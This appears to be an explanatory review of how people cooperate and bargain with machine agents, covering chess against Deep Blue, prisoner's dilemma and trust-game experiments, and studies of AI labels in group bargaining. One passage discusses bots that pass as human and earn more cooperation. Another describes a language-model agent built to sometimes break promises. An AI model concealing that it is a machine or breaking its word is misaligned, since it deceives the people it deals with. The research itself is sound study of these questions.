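# How opponents adapt once they know they are facing a machine agent

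## What changes when an opponent is known to be a machine

People and institutions often treat a program differently from a person in the same position. They may offer it less, expect fewer blunders from it, test it for mistakes it will repeat, or refuse to deal with it.

In 1996 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, lost a game to IBM's computer Deep Blue after pushing a central pawn on the second move. The Independent's chess writer thought the push was generally a good move but a mistake against a machine, because it opened up the position and open positions reward sheer calculation. Kasparov changed his approach for the rematch a year later. He won the first game with an opening that the Independent's *Chess* column described as an anti-computer special, meant to keep the two sides' pieces apart. In the second game, according to Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich's *A new era*, he chose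 a variation that he thought would not be in the computer's database of openings, but Deep Blue outplayed him.

A machine agent is a program that makes its own moves in an interaction. Examples include Deep Blue, trading algorithms, game bots, self-driving cars and language-model agents. An opponent is any person, institution or other program whose interests conflict at least partly with the agent's.

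Kasparov adjusted because of what he believed about Deep Blue's play. A player who learns that the opponent is a machine may have three further reasons to choose differently. The player may care less about what the machine earns. Looking for a weakness may be more worthwhile, because a program often follows a fixed policy (the rule by which it chooses its moves) and runs in many copies. The player may also be less afraid of retaliation or a damaged reputation.

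### Beliefs about the machine and concern for its payoff

Beliefs and concern fit into one formula. Suppose that a player picks the action with the highest value of

expected own payoff + α × expected payoff of the other side.

α is the weight the player puts on the other side's payoff. At α = 0 the player is purely selfish, at α = 1 the other side's payoff counts as much as the player's own, and a negative α means spite. The player's beliefs about how the other side will act enter the model through the expected payoffs.

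Take the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. A player who expects the partner to cooperate with probability 0.8 faces these averages:

| Choice | Own expected payoff | Partner's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4 | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4 |
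| Defect | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |

Defecting earns the player 1.8 more, while cooperating earns the partner 3.2 more. If the player weights the partner's payoff by α, cooperation is the better choice only when 3.2α exceeds 1.8, so α must exceed 0.5625. A player with α = 0.7 for people and 0.3 for machines cooperates with the person (4.78 against 4.34) and defects on the machine (3.42 against 4.26), even though the player expects both to behave the same way.

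Beliefs about a partner can also change behavior on their own, even if α is the same for every partner. If the partner cooperates with probability p, the threshold for α is (1 + p)/(4 − p), which rises with p. Someone with α = 0.5 would cooperate with a partner expected to cooperate half the time, where the threshold is about 0.43, but defect on one expected to cooperate 80% of the time. In a single round, then, a machine known for cooperating is more tempting to exploit.

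Many people also return kindness, which the formula has no term for. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, measured both concern and reciprocity. Their 899 decision-makers chose repeatedly between two ways of splitting money with a partner. When ahead, players would on average give up £0.53 to raise a human partner's payoff by £1, which corresponds to an α of 0.53. They would give up about £0.31 for a machine whose earnings went to a person, and close to nothing for a machine with no human beneficiary. Players who were behind gave almost no positive weight to any partner's payoff, human or machine. Players reciprocated kind moves by people and by machines that earned money for people, but not by machines with no human beneficiary.

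Delegates are machine agents that act for a named person or organisation, which keeps what they earn. An opponent who knows about the person behind a delegate has a reason to treat it better, but may prefer not to know. When von Schenk and colleagues gave players no information about what happened to the machine's earnings, the players were about as selfish as when the machine kept the money, and 41.9% of them said afterwards that nobody received it. Only 18.2% of people who read the instructions without playing, and so had nothing to gain from the answer, thought the same.

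Broader evidence also suggests that people treat machines differently more because they care less about them than because they fear betrayal. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) pooled 146 studies in which the human and the machine partner performed alike. People shared with and helped the machine less, by 0.65 standard deviations, but were about as willing to take a risk that depended on it (a difference of 0.02). The figure for sharing and helping comes from only nine studies. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) found that people's readiness to exploit cooperative machines differs between countries, so α for machines should not be treated as a constant of human nature.

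### Exploitability and the value of probing

A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what it expects the others to do. An equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player gains by changing only its own. In rock-paper-scissors, scored 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, at equilibrium both players choose each move at random a third of the time. A player who does this averages zero against any opponent, which *Student of Games* (2021), a paper on a general game-playing algorithm, describes as perfect defence. This guarantee holds in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, and it weakens with three or more players.

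Exploitability measures how far a policy's worst-case payoff falls short of what equilibrium play guarantees. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) calculates it by subtracting the policy's payoff against its most damaging opponent from the value of the game, which is the payoff equilibrium play guarantees. Consider a program that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a game. Always playing rock would earn nothing on average, and always playing scissors would lose 0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, and the program's exploitability is 0.25.

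In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who switches to scissors would win every game. Using it to exploit a person's habit of playing rock is therefore a gamble on how soon the person reacts. A machine with a fixed policy does not adapt during play, so exploiting it does not carry this risk.

Probing, or making moves mainly to learn how an opponent reacts, is more valuable against a machine agent that plays a fixed strategy than against a person who adapts. In rock-paper-scissors, a player can gather this information without losing on average by playing the equilibrium mix for 100 games. If the machine plays rock about 50 times instead of 33, that is more than three standard deviations above what an even mix would produce. Playing paper then gains an average of 0.25 points a game. That adds up to 5 points against a person who catches on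 after 20 games, but 250 points over a thousand games against the fixed program. The same strategy works equally well against every other copy of the program.

Some opponents don't need to probe the machine. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) notes that source code determines what an AI agent does, so others can sometimes predict it by reading the code or running a copy, though this takes resources. A copy of the rock-paper-scissors program would reveal the 50/25/25 mix, but not the next throw. In the model in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), one player can give up some of its payoff before the game to learn what the other will do. Predictability can also help the machine. The 2024 paper proves that simulation can increase trust and cooperation. For example, someone who can check that a program will repay an investment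 has less to fear from investing.

March (2019), in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 90 economic experiments with computer players. In two-player games of pure conflict, usually over 100 or more rounds, participants learned to exploit both badly chosen fixed policies and fairly sophisticated programs that adapted to them, often with very little information about the algorithm. In some markets, however, the better trading programs beat the people.

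### Retaliation and reputation

In a repeated game, even a selfish player (α = 0) may cooperate for fear of what comes next. Suppose each round of the prisoner's dilemma has a 90% chance of being followed by another, so that a player can expect nine more rounds on average. The partner cooperates until the player defects, then either defects for good, with probability q, or keeps cooperating regardless. A player who defects from then on gains 2 points immediately. In each later round, the player loses 2 points if the partner retaliates (1 instead of 3) and gains 2 if the partner does not (5 instead of 3). Against a person with q = 0.8, defecting changes the player's expected total by 2 + 9 × (0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 2) = −8.8 points. Against a program with q = 0.4, the change is +5.6. A selfish player would therefore cooperate with the person and defect on the program. Reputation can deter defection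 in the same way through third parties, but a player loses little by mistreating a partner if nobody who matters will hear of it or mind.

A machine whose moves are fixed in advance cannot retaliate, and March notes that rewarding or punishing such a player has no benefit. But a programmer can also make retaliation certain. In one experiment in the same review, researchers told participants that they might be facing a program that played tit-for-tat, which opens with cooperation and then copies the partner's last move. The more likely this was, the more the participants cooperated. Whether expectations about retaliation help or harm a machine agent therefore depends on what opponents think its policy is, and they can infer little about that from knowing only that it is a machine.

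### Separating the label from the machine's behaviour

Opponents also react to how a machine agent actually plays, which may be nothing like how a person plays. The label effect is the part of their reaction that comes purely from hearing that the other side is a machine, with that side's actual behaviour held fixed. To measure it, a researcher can cross the partner's true identity with its stated identity. The cooperation rates below are invented to show the arithmetic:

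| | Players hear "human" | Players hear "machine" |
|---|---|---|
| Partner is a human | 50% | 40% |
| Partner is a program | 60% | 50% |

Across each row, the machine label lowers the figure by 10 percentage points. This is a machine penalty, the loss in cooperation or payoff that a player suffers because others take it for a machine. Down each column, the program's own way of playing raises the figure by 10 points. Researchers who told everyone the truth would see only the top-left and bottom-right cells, both 50%, and would wrongly conclude that nothing had changed. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, collected data for all four cells using a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

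The other design uses only human players but labels some of them as AI on the others' screens. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) used this design with groups of three. Since people make all the decisions under the same rules, any consistent difference between players labeled as AI and those who aren't must stem from the label.

Both designs have drawbacks. They require deception, which many experimental economists reject, and participants may see through it. About 9% of those Godazgar and colleagues asked said they had doubted the AI labels. In repeated play, the partner's moves can change even when its policy is fixed. A person who receives stingy offers because of an AI label may bargain harder in reply, and the measured effect then includes both players' later reactions. Neither design shows which of the four reasons is at work, so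 a researcher has to change the game to find out. A one-sided split of money, in which the recipient makes no move, isolates concern for the partner by removing retaliation and any need to predict what the partner will do. Varying who receives the machine's earnings also tests concern, and asking players for their predictions during the game would test beliefs.

With careful design, experiments can avoid deceiving participants about their opponents. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, had 1,395 people bid in an auction for a prize of 100 points in which both bidders pay and only the higher one wins. Some participants read that they faced one named type of opponent, some that they had an even chance of facing either of two types, and some only that they faced "an opponent". Every statement was true. Each type of opponent appeared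 under several descriptions, so the researchers could separate the effect of the description from that of the opponent. Mentioning a human as a possible opponent raised the typical closing price by 6.7 points, while mentioning an AI "trained to play optimally" lowered it by 8.8. Mentioning just "an AI" or "an AI trained to imitate humans" had no detectable effect.

The wording of a disclosure (the statement that tells other parties they are dealing with a machine agent) can therefore matter more than the fact that the agent is a machine. People also do not always believe what they are told about an opponent. Of the participants who had read, truthfully, that their opponent was certainly human, 61.4% guessed after the last round that they had played an AI. Ferraz and Houf assigned descriptions by session rather than by person, so other differences between sessions could have affected the estimates.

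Telling people that they are playing with a machine sometimes has no measurable effect. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put a bot into groups whose members saw only the group's combined contributions, and any effect of calling it AI was smaller than 5% of what each player had to spend. Older results need careful interpretation. About half the experiments in March's review used programs that played an equilibrium policy, and most of these explained the policy to participants in full. People generally played more selfishly and more rationally in response, but they were responding to a precise description of their opponent as well as to its being a machine.

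Outside the laboratory the two effects usually occur together. Kasparov knew that Deep Blue was a computer, and he also knew how it had played the year before, so nobody can say how much of his preparation was a response to the label and how much to its play. The same goes for a trader who learns that a rival is an algorithm after watching its orders for months, or a driver who recognises a self-driving car and has seen how readily such cars brake. Field data mostly fall in the two honest cells of the table, and even those may not be comparable, because the people who deal with machines are often not a random sample and the stakes can differ. Opponents may also infer from a machine's behaviour that it is a machine, without being told. A company could isolate the label effect for its own program by telling a random half of its counterparties that they are dealing with a program and leaving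 the program unchanged. Ferraz and Houf suggest a similar design for procurement platforms, in which different human bidders would see different descriptions of the algorithmic bidders.

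## Cooperation games with partners labelled as machines

People who cooperate less with a machine than with a person may be protecting themselves from it or taking advantage of it. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) set out to distinguish these motives. Players who expect a machine to act selfishly may defect to avoid losing out, in which case their beliefs explain the defection. If they expect it to cooperate but still defect more often than they would against a person, the more likely cause is a lower α, the weight they put on their partner's payoff.

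### Trust and exploitation in one-shot games

Karpus and colleagues ran nine experiments with 1,975 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played one game, once, after the researchers told them truthfully whether their partner was another participant or "artificial intelligence software that makes its own choices". The researchers first recorded how often people cooperated with each other in a game, then programmed the AI to cooperate at the same rate. Because participants faced the same odds of cooperation in both conditions and would never meet their partner again, the difference in their behaviour is a fairly clean measure of the label's effect.

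Eight of the experiments used standard games, with points worth 2 cents each. In the Trust game, the first player can stop, giving both players 30 points, or let the second player choose between 70 points each and 100 for herself and nothing for the first player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time. They get 70 each if both cooperate and 30 each if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the cooperator gets 0. In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome and gives both players 0, while a lone cooperator gets 20. In Stag Hunt, two cooperators get 100 each and a defector gets 50 whatever the partner does, so a player earns less by defecting on a cooperative partner. The ninth experiment used a new game, Reciprocity.

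These were the results the first time the researchers ran each game:

| Game and role | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected the human to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
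| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |
| Reciprocity, first decision | 86% | 91% | – | – |
| Reciprocity, last decision | 43% | 22% | – | – |

The clearest evidence comes from the second player in the Trust game, who already knows that her partner has cooperated and doesn't have to predict the partner's choice. If she cooperates, she gives up 30 points and her partner gains 70, so cooperating is worthwhile to her if α, the weight she puts on her partner's points, exceeds 30/70, or about 0.43. Three quarters of the participants cooperated with a person, and one third cooperated with an AI.

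Distrust of machines should show up in games where a player has to rely on the partner. A selfish first player in the Trust game should hand over the decision if the chance of a cooperative reply is above 43%, and a selfish player in Stag Hunt should cooperate if the partner is more likely than not to cooperate. Participants took both risks about as often with an AI as with a person. The Stag Hunt results are also evidence against the idea that people simply want to beat machines. Players who expected the AI to cooperate could have finished ahead of it by giving up 50 points, but 91% of them cooperated. The figure for a human partner was 98%, and Karpus and colleagues attribute the small difference to participants being less sure of their predictions about the AI.

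The evidence from the other two games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, is weaker. Their 13-point gaps are significant at the 5% level in the researchers' one-sided tests but fall just short in two-sided tests. Participants also earned nothing for accurate predictions, so some may have answered carelessly. Still, the pattern fits exploitation. Among players who said they expected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 71% cooperated with a person and 54% with an AI. In Chicken, the figures were 73% and 57%.

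Participants had been told that developers were making the AI sensitive to outcomes in much the way people are, which could have affected these results. In 2020 Karpus and colleagues ran the Trust game and Chicken again with 636 new participants. Half of them read that the AI earned money for an institution it represented, and the other half read nothing about how it reasoned. Neither group expected less cooperation from the AI than from a person, and second players in the Trust game still exploited it. But in Chicken, more people cooperated with the AI than before. The researchers attribute this partly to people being less inclined to exploit the AI and partly to people being more cautious and cooperative in general, perhaps because of the pandemic.

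The first player in the Trust game may cooperate out of self-interest, since cooperating earns more if the second player replies fairly. The Reciprocity game rules out this motive. After the first player chooses to continue, the second player can make a move that earns her nothing extra and lets the first player exploit her. The first player then either splits four stars equally, at 50 cents a star, or keeps them all. Splitting costs the first player $1 and gives the partner $1, so concern for the partner's payoff justifies it only if the first player values the partner's money at least as much as their own (α ≥ 1). Few people value a stranger's money that highly, so many of the 43% who split with a person were probably repaying a kindness. Only 22% split with an AI that had made the same move.

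After each game, participants rated their feelings about the outcome from 0 to 6. Those who kept all four stars felt significantly less guilty if the partner was an AI. Guilt plausibly keeps people from exploiting each other, and its absence would explain why they hold back less with machines. But participants gave the ratings after making their choice, and the comparison includes only those who chose to exploit. People who would have felt very guilty about cheating a person had probably cooperated, so the comparison leaves them out. The measured gap in guilt is therefore more likely too small than too large, but the ratings cannot show that guilt drove the decisions.

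Another explanation, from Karpus and colleagues, is that people cooperate when they think both sides are giving something up. A machine that cooperates may seem only to be following its program, not resisting a temptation as a person would, so people see no sacrifice to reciprocate. None of the nine experiments tests this explanation against the one based on guilt.

### Fifty rounds with a true or false label

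In a repeated game, a player who exploits a machine in one round may lose its cooperation in later rounds. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, covering all four combinations of the partner's true and stated identity (human or machine). The machine partner was S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection.

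The label made no significant difference in the first round, when participants had no other information about their partner. From the second round on, they cooperated less with a partner they believed to be a bot, regardless of what that partner had done so far. The gap was about ten percentage points and lasted until the end of the 50 rounds.

Participants also cooperated more with S++ than with humans, in 46% of rounds versus 41%, averaged over both labels. Cooperation between people declined over the game, while S++ kept its partners cooperating at a steady rate. S++ therefore did best when participants thought it was human, and better than actual humans did. When participants knew it was a bot, it did worse than a human known to be human, and it caught up only in the late rounds because cooperation between people had fallen by then.

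Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues call this a tradeoff between transparency, meaning telling people that their partner is a machine, and efficiency, meaning how much cooperation the machine obtains. To try to get around the tradeoff, they told another 190 people that their partner was a bot and that, according to past data, players do better when they treat it like a person. These people behaved much like those who had only been told that it was a bot.

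Low concern for the machine does not fully explain these results. In the Trust game, exploiting the AI gained a player an extra 30 points, but S++ could punish defection, and participants who cooperated more with it tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58). This correlation does not prove that cooperating raised earnings, since some of these players may have done well because S++ happened to settle into cooperation early. Even so, many of the people who defected on the bot probably lost money by doing so. They may have doubted that a bot would reward cooperation, or been slow to notice that it did. The researchers did not ask participants what they expected, so the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations from lower concern.

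The ten-point gap also includes the bot's reaction to how people treated it. S++ keeps a running estimate of its expected payoff, starting at 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation. As the estimate falls, S++ becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation. The estimate fell further when participants knew they were playing a bot, because they defected more. People then responded to the resulting change in the bot's behaviour. The whole gap matters to a company deciding whether to disclose, but it overstates how much the label alone changes a person's choice at any given moment.

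The researchers think the people who deal with bots should decide whether bots may hide what they are. Those people cannot consent case by case, because asking permission to pass as human gives the machine away. The researchers suggest that a society could instead agree on a general policy in advance, as orchestras did when they began to audition musicians behind a screen. The comparison is imperfect, as they acknowledge, because a screen hides information to make hiring fairer, while a bot that passes as human deceives the person it is dealing with. They also limit the finding to this one kind of disclosure and this one measure of success.

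### Other games, countries and beneficiaries

Pooled experiments do not clearly show that people care less about machines in every kind of game. In the 2025 preprint of their meta-analysis, Zhou and colleagues combined 468 effect sizes from 146 of the 162 eligible studies they found. Besides the gap in sharing and helping, people behaved less morally towards machines, or felt less guilt, by 0.38 standard deviations across eight studies. But in strategic economic behaviour, the category closest to the games in this section, the gap was only 0.09 standard deviations across 13 studies, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 against machines to 0.01 in their favour.

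This is hard to reconcile with the Trust game, where the drop from 75% to 34% is about one standard deviation under the usual conversion. The drop in the Prisoner's Dilemma is about 0.3. One explanation is that the category mixes different kinds of decision. Only second players in the Trust game treated the AI worse, so the average for that game alone would depend on its mix of first and second players. Small American online samples may also have produced an unusually large effect. The studies in the meta-analysis appeared between 2003 and 2024, and no study that used generative AI met the inclusion criteria. Most of the studies tested single encounters between two parties, so they provide little evidence about repeated games or groups. *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate*, a meta-analysis of 24 articles, found that people drive slightly less cooperatively towards autonomous vehicles, by 0.19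 standard deviations.

Nationality seems to matter as well. For *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues translated the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma into Japanese and ran them with 600 people in Japan. They compared the results with those of the 604 Americans who had played the same games in 2019:

| Cooperation rate | Japan, with a human | Japan, with an AI | US, with a human | US, with an AI |
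|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

Guilt followed the same pattern. Americans who had exploited a cooperative partner rated their guilt at 1.5 on average if the partner was a person and 0.7 if it was an AI. Japanese participants rated their guilt at 2.5 on average after exploiting an AI, and about the same after exploiting a person. This fits the idea that guilt restrains people from exploiting a partner, but a comparison of two countries cannot establish it, since Japan and the United States differ in many other ways.

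The claim in the paper's abstract that exploitation of machines is absent in Japan is stronger than the data support. Among the Japanese participants who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 69% cooperated with a person and 61% with an AI. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap of that size if it was real. The data better support the narrower claim that cooperation drops less with an AI partner in Japan than in the United States, and this evidence comes mostly from the Trust game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference between the countries was not statistically significant among players who expected cooperation. The Japanese data also date from 2021, during the pandemic and two years after the American data.

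In all these one-shot games, the AI's winnings went to nobody or to an unnamed institution. Real machine agents usually act for someone, and people might hold back if they knew that a person would bear the loss. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Universitat Jaume I in Spain with an artificial agent that played on behalf of a human. Participants were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a person in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, but they cooperated less with the agent when they played a fixed number of rounds with the same partner. They were also more likely to defect while expecting cooperation when their partner was the agent, even though a person would bear the loss.

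The one-shot result fits von Schenk and colleagues' finding that a human beneficiary partly restores people's concern for a machine's earnings. The repeated result needs a further explanation, which may be that participants thought the agent less likely than a person to retaliate. If so, a human beneficiary would not remove the penalty, because the beneficiary does not choose the agent's moves. The experiment did not test this explanation directly. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes research that also found less trust, fairness and cooperation when people knew that an AI was deciding for their partner. People behaved normally when they were unsure whether an AI was involved.

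### Conditions under which the penalty shrinks

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) found in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* that the most generous machine did not receive the most cooperation. Their 1,152 participants played the prisoner's dilemma for several rounds, with a new partner each time, and exchanged two rounds of messages before each choice. Some played with people and others with one of three kinds of language-model agent, and everyone knew whether their partners were people or machines. The cooperative agent aimed to help its partner, the selfish agent pursued only its own payoff, and the fair agent balanced its own interest against the common interest, slightly favouring its own.

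Participants cooperated with the fair agent about as often as with people. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with the cooperative agent and about one standard deviation less with the selfish agent. The cooperative agent cooperated almost every time and kept its promises, while the fair agent sometimes promised to cooperate and then defected.

Part of this fits the formula in the first section, under which a reliably cooperative partner is more tempting to exploit. But the same formula implies that the selfish agent should have received the most cooperation, and it received the least. Concern for the partner's payoff therefore cannot account for the whole pattern. Participants' beliefs about what others would do predicted their behaviour better. Wang and colleagues paid them for accurate guesses about how often other participants had cooperated. Guesses were higher for the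 fair agent than for any other partner, including humans. Guesses for the cooperative agent were split, with some participants expecting others to return its generosity and some expecting them to exploit it.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that occasional broken promises help, since cooperation was highest with the one of the three agents that broke its promises now and then. But the agents also differed in what they wrote and how they reasoned, so a better test would vary the rate of broken promises within a single agent.

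The experiment shows that people can cooperate as much with a partner they know is a machine as with a person, but it does not show that the label has no effect. Wang and colleagues did not make the agents behave like the human partners, so their comparison is between the two honest cells of the table in the first section, and the agents' good conduct could have hidden a label effect. There are signs that it did, because participants generally broke their promises to agents more often than their promises to people, even though the fair agent reached agreements to cooperate more often than people did with each other.

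Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 126 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with GPT-5.2 and chat with it, either before every round or only before the first round of each game. They compared the results with data on 108 people who had played each other in an earlier experiment. Cooperation with the model started at a similar level but then levelled off, while cooperation between people rose until it was almost complete. Chatting before every round helped people cooperate with each other but had no detectable effect on cooperation with the model.

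*Playing Against the Machine* also reports a difference in strategy. People who chatted with the model only at the start favoured grim trigger (cooperating until the partner defects once, then defecting for good), while pairs of people in the same condition settled on the more forgiving tit-for-tat. Conversations with the model contained more explicit commitments to a strategy but fewer emotional and social messages than those between people. Participants seem to have treated the exchange with the model as a deal and been less willing to forgive it. Since the human pairs come from a separate experiment, differences in participants or procedure could account for some of the gap.

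Giving players ways to respond to each other's conduct can also help. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues studied nearly 2,000 people in a repeated public goods game, in which players pay into a common pot that benefits everyone. Letting players either reward or punish each other raised cooperation with supposed machines, but it remained lower than with humans. The gap disappeared only when players could do both.

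The label may have little effect in larger groups. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut found hardly any effect of calling a group member AI when the others saw only total contributions. They point to conditional cooperation, the well-documented habit of contributing more when others do and holding back when they don't. A player who follows this rule needs to know only the total, not who contributed it. Players in such a group also couldn't punish or exploit the machine without doing the same to the people in it. The machine would lose this protection if members could see each player's contribution and direct their response at it.

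Differences in design account for much of the disagreement between these studies. The largest penalty, in the American Trust game, comes from a decision that affects one identifiable machine, which has already cooperated and cannot respond. The penalty is small or absent where cooperating is in the player's own interest, as in Stag Hunt, or where the machine's share is mixed in with other people's. The studies also differ in whether they control the machine's behaviour. Karpus and colleagues matched the AI's behaviour to that of people, so their gap reflects the label and the description that came with it. Wang and colleagues let behaviour vary, so the lack of a gap in their study means that the fair agent's behaviour offset any penalty from the label.

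## Bargaining with counterparts labelled as AI

In the cooperation games, the researchers fixed the payoff for each outcome in advance. Bargainers set the terms themselves, so a party that others take for a machine can end up with a smaller share of the money. When three or more parties bargain, the others can also strike a deal without it. Godazgar and colleagues put false AI labels on human players and measured both kinds of loss.

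### Three players and a shrinking pot

The 2,234 participants, all in the United States, bargained online in groups of three. In each round, a group had 12 points to divide on a triangular grid, where each cell represented one way to split them. Players could communicate only by moving to a cell to propose its split or joining another player there to accept it. Two players had to share a cell for ten seconds to make the split final. The third player received a share only by joining them in that time.

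A point was worth £0.255 at the start of a round and lost value steadily until it was worth nothing after two minutes, so delay cost every player money. Three players who settled on an even split after 30 seconds would earn about £0.77 each. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and each player received a bonus based on one round chosen at random.

Players saw each opponent labelled "Human" or "AI" but did not know their own label, so those labelled AI had no reason to start out bargaining differently from anyone else.

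In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of £0.725 a round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled Human. Players already offered less to opponents labelled AI in their opening proposals. When facing one opponent of each kind, players labelled Human offered 3.33 points to the Human and 2.39 to the AI, while players labelled AI offered 3.23 and 2.58 respectively. The pay gap showed little sign of closing over the ten rounds, even though the supposed AI players played like people.

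Players labelled AI were part of the final deal in 83.5% of rounds and earned £0.873 on average when they were. For players labelled Human, the figures were 88.2% and £0.996. Multiplying each pair gives about £0.73 and £0.88 a round, and the gap of £0.15 has two parts:

- Exclusion: a difference of 4.7 percentage points in inclusion, times the average pay of an included player (about £0.93), comes to £0.044, or 29% of the gap.
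- Worse terms: a difference of £0.123 in pay, times the average inclusion rate (about 86%), comes to £0.106, or 71%.

This breakdown doesn't establish causes, because the two parts depend on each other. A player labelled AI who held out for an equal share might have been left out of more deals, so accepting less may have been necessary to be included. The rules of the game don't determine the result either, since in earlier experiments with the same bargaining structure, which Godazgar and colleagues cite, women earned less than men mostly because they were excluded.

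Players labelled AI got worse terms even when all three players joined the final deal, which happened in 57.8% of the agreements with complete records. In the mixed groups, the AI label reduced a player's earnings from such deals by about £0.117 a round. Unanimity is weak evidence of fairness here because once two players share a cell, the third can either accept what is on offer or try to lure one of them away within ten seconds. The last player to join received 2.6 points fewer than the first. Players labelled AI were not reliably more likely to join last, but they received about half a point less than players labelled Human after adjusting for the order of joining. A regulator who checked only whether agreements included people represented by AI would therefore miss most of the disadvantage.

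The penalty depended on how the other players were labelled. A lone AI grouped with two Humans earned £0.223 less than they did, while in groups with two AIs and one Human the gap was £0.117. In groups where everyone was labelled AI, players averaged £0.768, not far below the £0.805 in all-Human groups. The averages for a group with one AI and two Humans add up to about £2.42 a round, the same as for an all-Human group. The label therefore shifted money from the AI to the two Humans with almost no loss to the group, whereas defection in a prisoner's dilemma reduces the pair's total earnings.

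Some of the exclusion came from players labelled Human pairing up. When they faced one opponent of each kind and made a two-player deal, it was with the other Human 62.9% of the time. For players labelled AI, the figure was 52.8%, which is statistically compatible with no preference. Avoidance may be stronger when people can pick their opponent before bargaining starts. In *For What It's Worth*, Erlei, Das and colleagues (2022) let responders choose whom to bargain with, and many preferred a human to an autonomous AI even when it cost them money.

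### The prediction that failed

Godazgar and colleagues also expected players to keep more for themselves in two-player deals with an AI than in deals with a Human. Players kept 5.37 points with an AI partner and 5.26 with a Human one. In the statistical model, they kept 0.18 points more with an AI partner (95% confidence interval from 0.03 less to 0.39 more), so any advantage in having an AI partner is small. The researchers had originally planned one-sided tests, under which the difference in points would be just significant (p = 0.044) and the difference in money would not (p = 0.076). They used stricter two-sided tests throughout and treat the prediction as unsupported.

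This seems to conflict with the finding that AI players lost mostly through worse terms, but the limits of the test may explain the difference. It covered only two-player deals, which were fewer than half of the total. In a three-player deal, the other two players share what the AI player gives up, so each gains less than the AI player loses. The test also covered only completed deals, and a player who demanded too much from an AI partner may have ended up with no deal or a different partner.

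The design also shows only how people react to a label on someone who bargains like a person, and real machine agents often bargain differently. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had people and language models trade coloured chips in separate groups of three. The people and GPT-4o made similar total gains. But the model proposed cautious trades that were generous to its partners, and other copies of it usually accepted them, while people made more even-handed proposals that were rejected more often. An agent that concedes this readily could be a more popular partner than the players labelled AI in Godazgar and colleagues' game, and could also earn even less than they did.

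The labels were also unusually hard to ignore. They stayed on the screen throughout, and the researchers excluded anyone who could not recall them afterwards. About 31% of those who joined a group are missing from the final sample, and the published counts do not show dropouts by label. A large difference in dropout rates between the labels is unlikely, because the design assigned them equally often and the final sample had 1,116 players labelled Human and 1,118 labelled AI.

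### Alternating offers with GPT-5.4

An experiment that falsely labels an opponent as AI can't show how people bargain with an actual machine. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 students in Osaka play ten rounds of a two-player game, with a new opponent and a newly drawn role each round. Player 1 offers player 2 a share of 100 points. If player 2 refuses, player 2 makes a counteroffer, and if player 1 refuses that, player 1 makes a last offer. If player 2 refuses the last offer, both get nothing. At the counteroffer, player 1's points are worth 60% of their original value and player 2's are worth 40%. At the last offer, they are worth 36% and 16%.

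If both players cared only about money, player 1 would open by offering 16 of the 100 points and player 2 would accept. This follows from working backwards. At the last stage, player 2 would accept almost nothing, so player 1 could count on 100 points, by then worth 36 to player 1. At the second stage, player 2 would therefore have to offer 60 points to player 1 (60 × 0.6 = 36) and would keep 40, worth 16 to player 2. Player 2 would thus have no reason to refuse an opening offer of 16, but hardly anyone opened that low.

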